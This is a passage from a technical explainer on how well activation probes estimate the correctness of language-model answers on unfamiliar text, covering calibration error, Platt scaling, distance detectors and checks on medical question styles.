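| Textbook | 0.81 | 0.64 | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| Patient | 0.73 | 0.97 | 64.5% | 67.5% |
| Clinical note | 0.68 | 1.00 | 59.5% | 65.0% |
| Colloquial | 0.70 | 0.04 | 63.0% | 68.0% |

Despite the wide range, changing the threshold recovers only 3 to 5.5 percentage points of accuracy on the unfamiliar styles. Even with the best threshold, accuracy stays well below the textbook figure, so most of the loss comes from poorer ranking. Mishra and colleagues chose each threshold on the test statements and used whichever layer worked best for each style, so some of the variation may reflect chance or differences between layers.

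Calibration was poor even on familiar text. The next table gives the average expected calibration error (ECE) for the four models.

| Writing style | Raw probe | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical note | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Colloquial | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |
| Average | 0.341 | 0.135 | 0.234 |

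The researchers fitted each calibrator on only about 100 statements and tested it on about 100 others. They suggest that isotonic regression overfitted. With a test set this small, chance alone could give a perfectly calibrated probe an ECE approaching 0.10, so the textbook results after calibration may be about as good as this test can show.

Larger training sets can produce much better probabilities. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) studied judges, which are language models that compare two answers and choose the better one. They trained probes on about 23,000 comparisons, minimizing the Brier score, to predict whether the judge's choice was right. On held-out comparisons with objectively correct answers, the probes' ECE ranged from 0.018 to 0.075 across six models. On JudgeBench, which was not in the training data, it ranged from 0.048 to 0.135, and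 the probes were better calibrated than the judges' stated confidence for every model.

On a second new benchmark, RewardBench, the probes were less well calibrated than stated confidence for all six models, with ECEs of 0.067 to 0.190. The judges were more accurate there, and the probes were underconfident. A change in accuracy could cause this underconfidence without any change in direction. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time in training and 90% of the time on an easier benchmark. If nothing else changes, the odds of a correct verdict rise by a factor of about 3.9, so every score needs to rise by 1.35 in log-odds. Radharapu and colleagues instead attribute the result to the probes' generally cautious estimates. We can't tell from calibration figures alone which explanation is right.

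*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2027) leaves the same ambiguity, because it gives only the ECE for its transfer results, which can't distinguish a wrong direction from a shift in scores. With 500 training examples, probes that read the activation before an answer had an average ECE between 0.189 and 0.261 on the dataset they were trained on, depending on the model. On another dataset from the same domain, such as a second set of mathematics problems, the average ECE was between 0.285 and 0.344. Training the early probe to imitate a probe that read the activation after the answer reduced this to between 0.252 and 0.310. Transfer between domains was inconsistent.

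### When the activation itself is extreme

If every activation on a new kind of text were twice as long, the w·h term of the score would double. The order of the answers would stay the same, so the AUROC wouldn't reveal the problem. Correct and incorrect answers would both get more extreme scores, whereas a common shift moves all scores in the same direction. The lopsided acceptance rates on clinical notes look more like a shift, although both effects could be present.

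Mishra and colleagues report that, for some combinations of model and style, the probes' probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or nearly all close to 1. They don't relate this to activation length. Their evidence on distance comes from surface measures of the text. On every measure, patients' questions from an online forum differed more from MedQA than MedMCQA did. Yet the probes on the two larger models did better on the forum questions, with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.70, than on MedMCQA, where it was 0.56 to 0.60. Across the rewritten styles, however, the probes did worst on the text that was least predictable to a reference language model.

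How different two texts look is a poor measure of the distance between their activations, because a language model may represent two very different sentences in similar ways. None of these studies reports in its main results how a probe's error changes with distance from the training activations. That would require grouping labelled test examples by distance and measuring AUROC and calibration in each group. Until someone does this, the claim that probes become overconfident far from the training activations rests mainly on the formula for the score.

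### What a user can check

A user can check a probe on new text in two ways without labels. The first is to compare the range of its raw scores on the new text with the range on held-out familiar text. A shift doesn't prove an error, since the new text may contain more correct answers. The second is to compare activation lengths. Rescaling every activation to a fixed length before training the probe removes the effect of length, but it also hides unusual lengths, so a user should record the lengths before rescaling.

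The probe's AUROC on labelled examples from the new text shows whether recalibration is enough. If it is close to its old value, Platt scaling on some of those examples can correct a shift in the scores or a slope that is too steep, and the rest can be used to test the result. If the AUROC has fallen sharply, the probe needs retraining, preferably on several kinds of text. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect examples, an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.07, so a sample of this size is large enough to detect a fall of 0.2 but not one of 0.05.

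The detectors from the previous section can also test distance on activations, as a separate step. For the Mahalanobis detector, 800 examples are too few to determine a covariance matrix for 4,096 features. One solution is to keep only the main directions of variation, as Kale did with 128. The detector would then miss changes outside those directions, so the user should also measure how much of each activation lies outside them.

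A probe can give a wrong answer high probability even on text that passes the distance test. One of the held-out MedQA questions, written in the same textbook style as the training data, was about p-values in statistics. The Llama-3-8B probe gave the wrong answer a probability of 1.000 and the correct answer 0.003. Platt scaling changed these to 0.795 and 0.249, so the wrong answer still had the higher probability.
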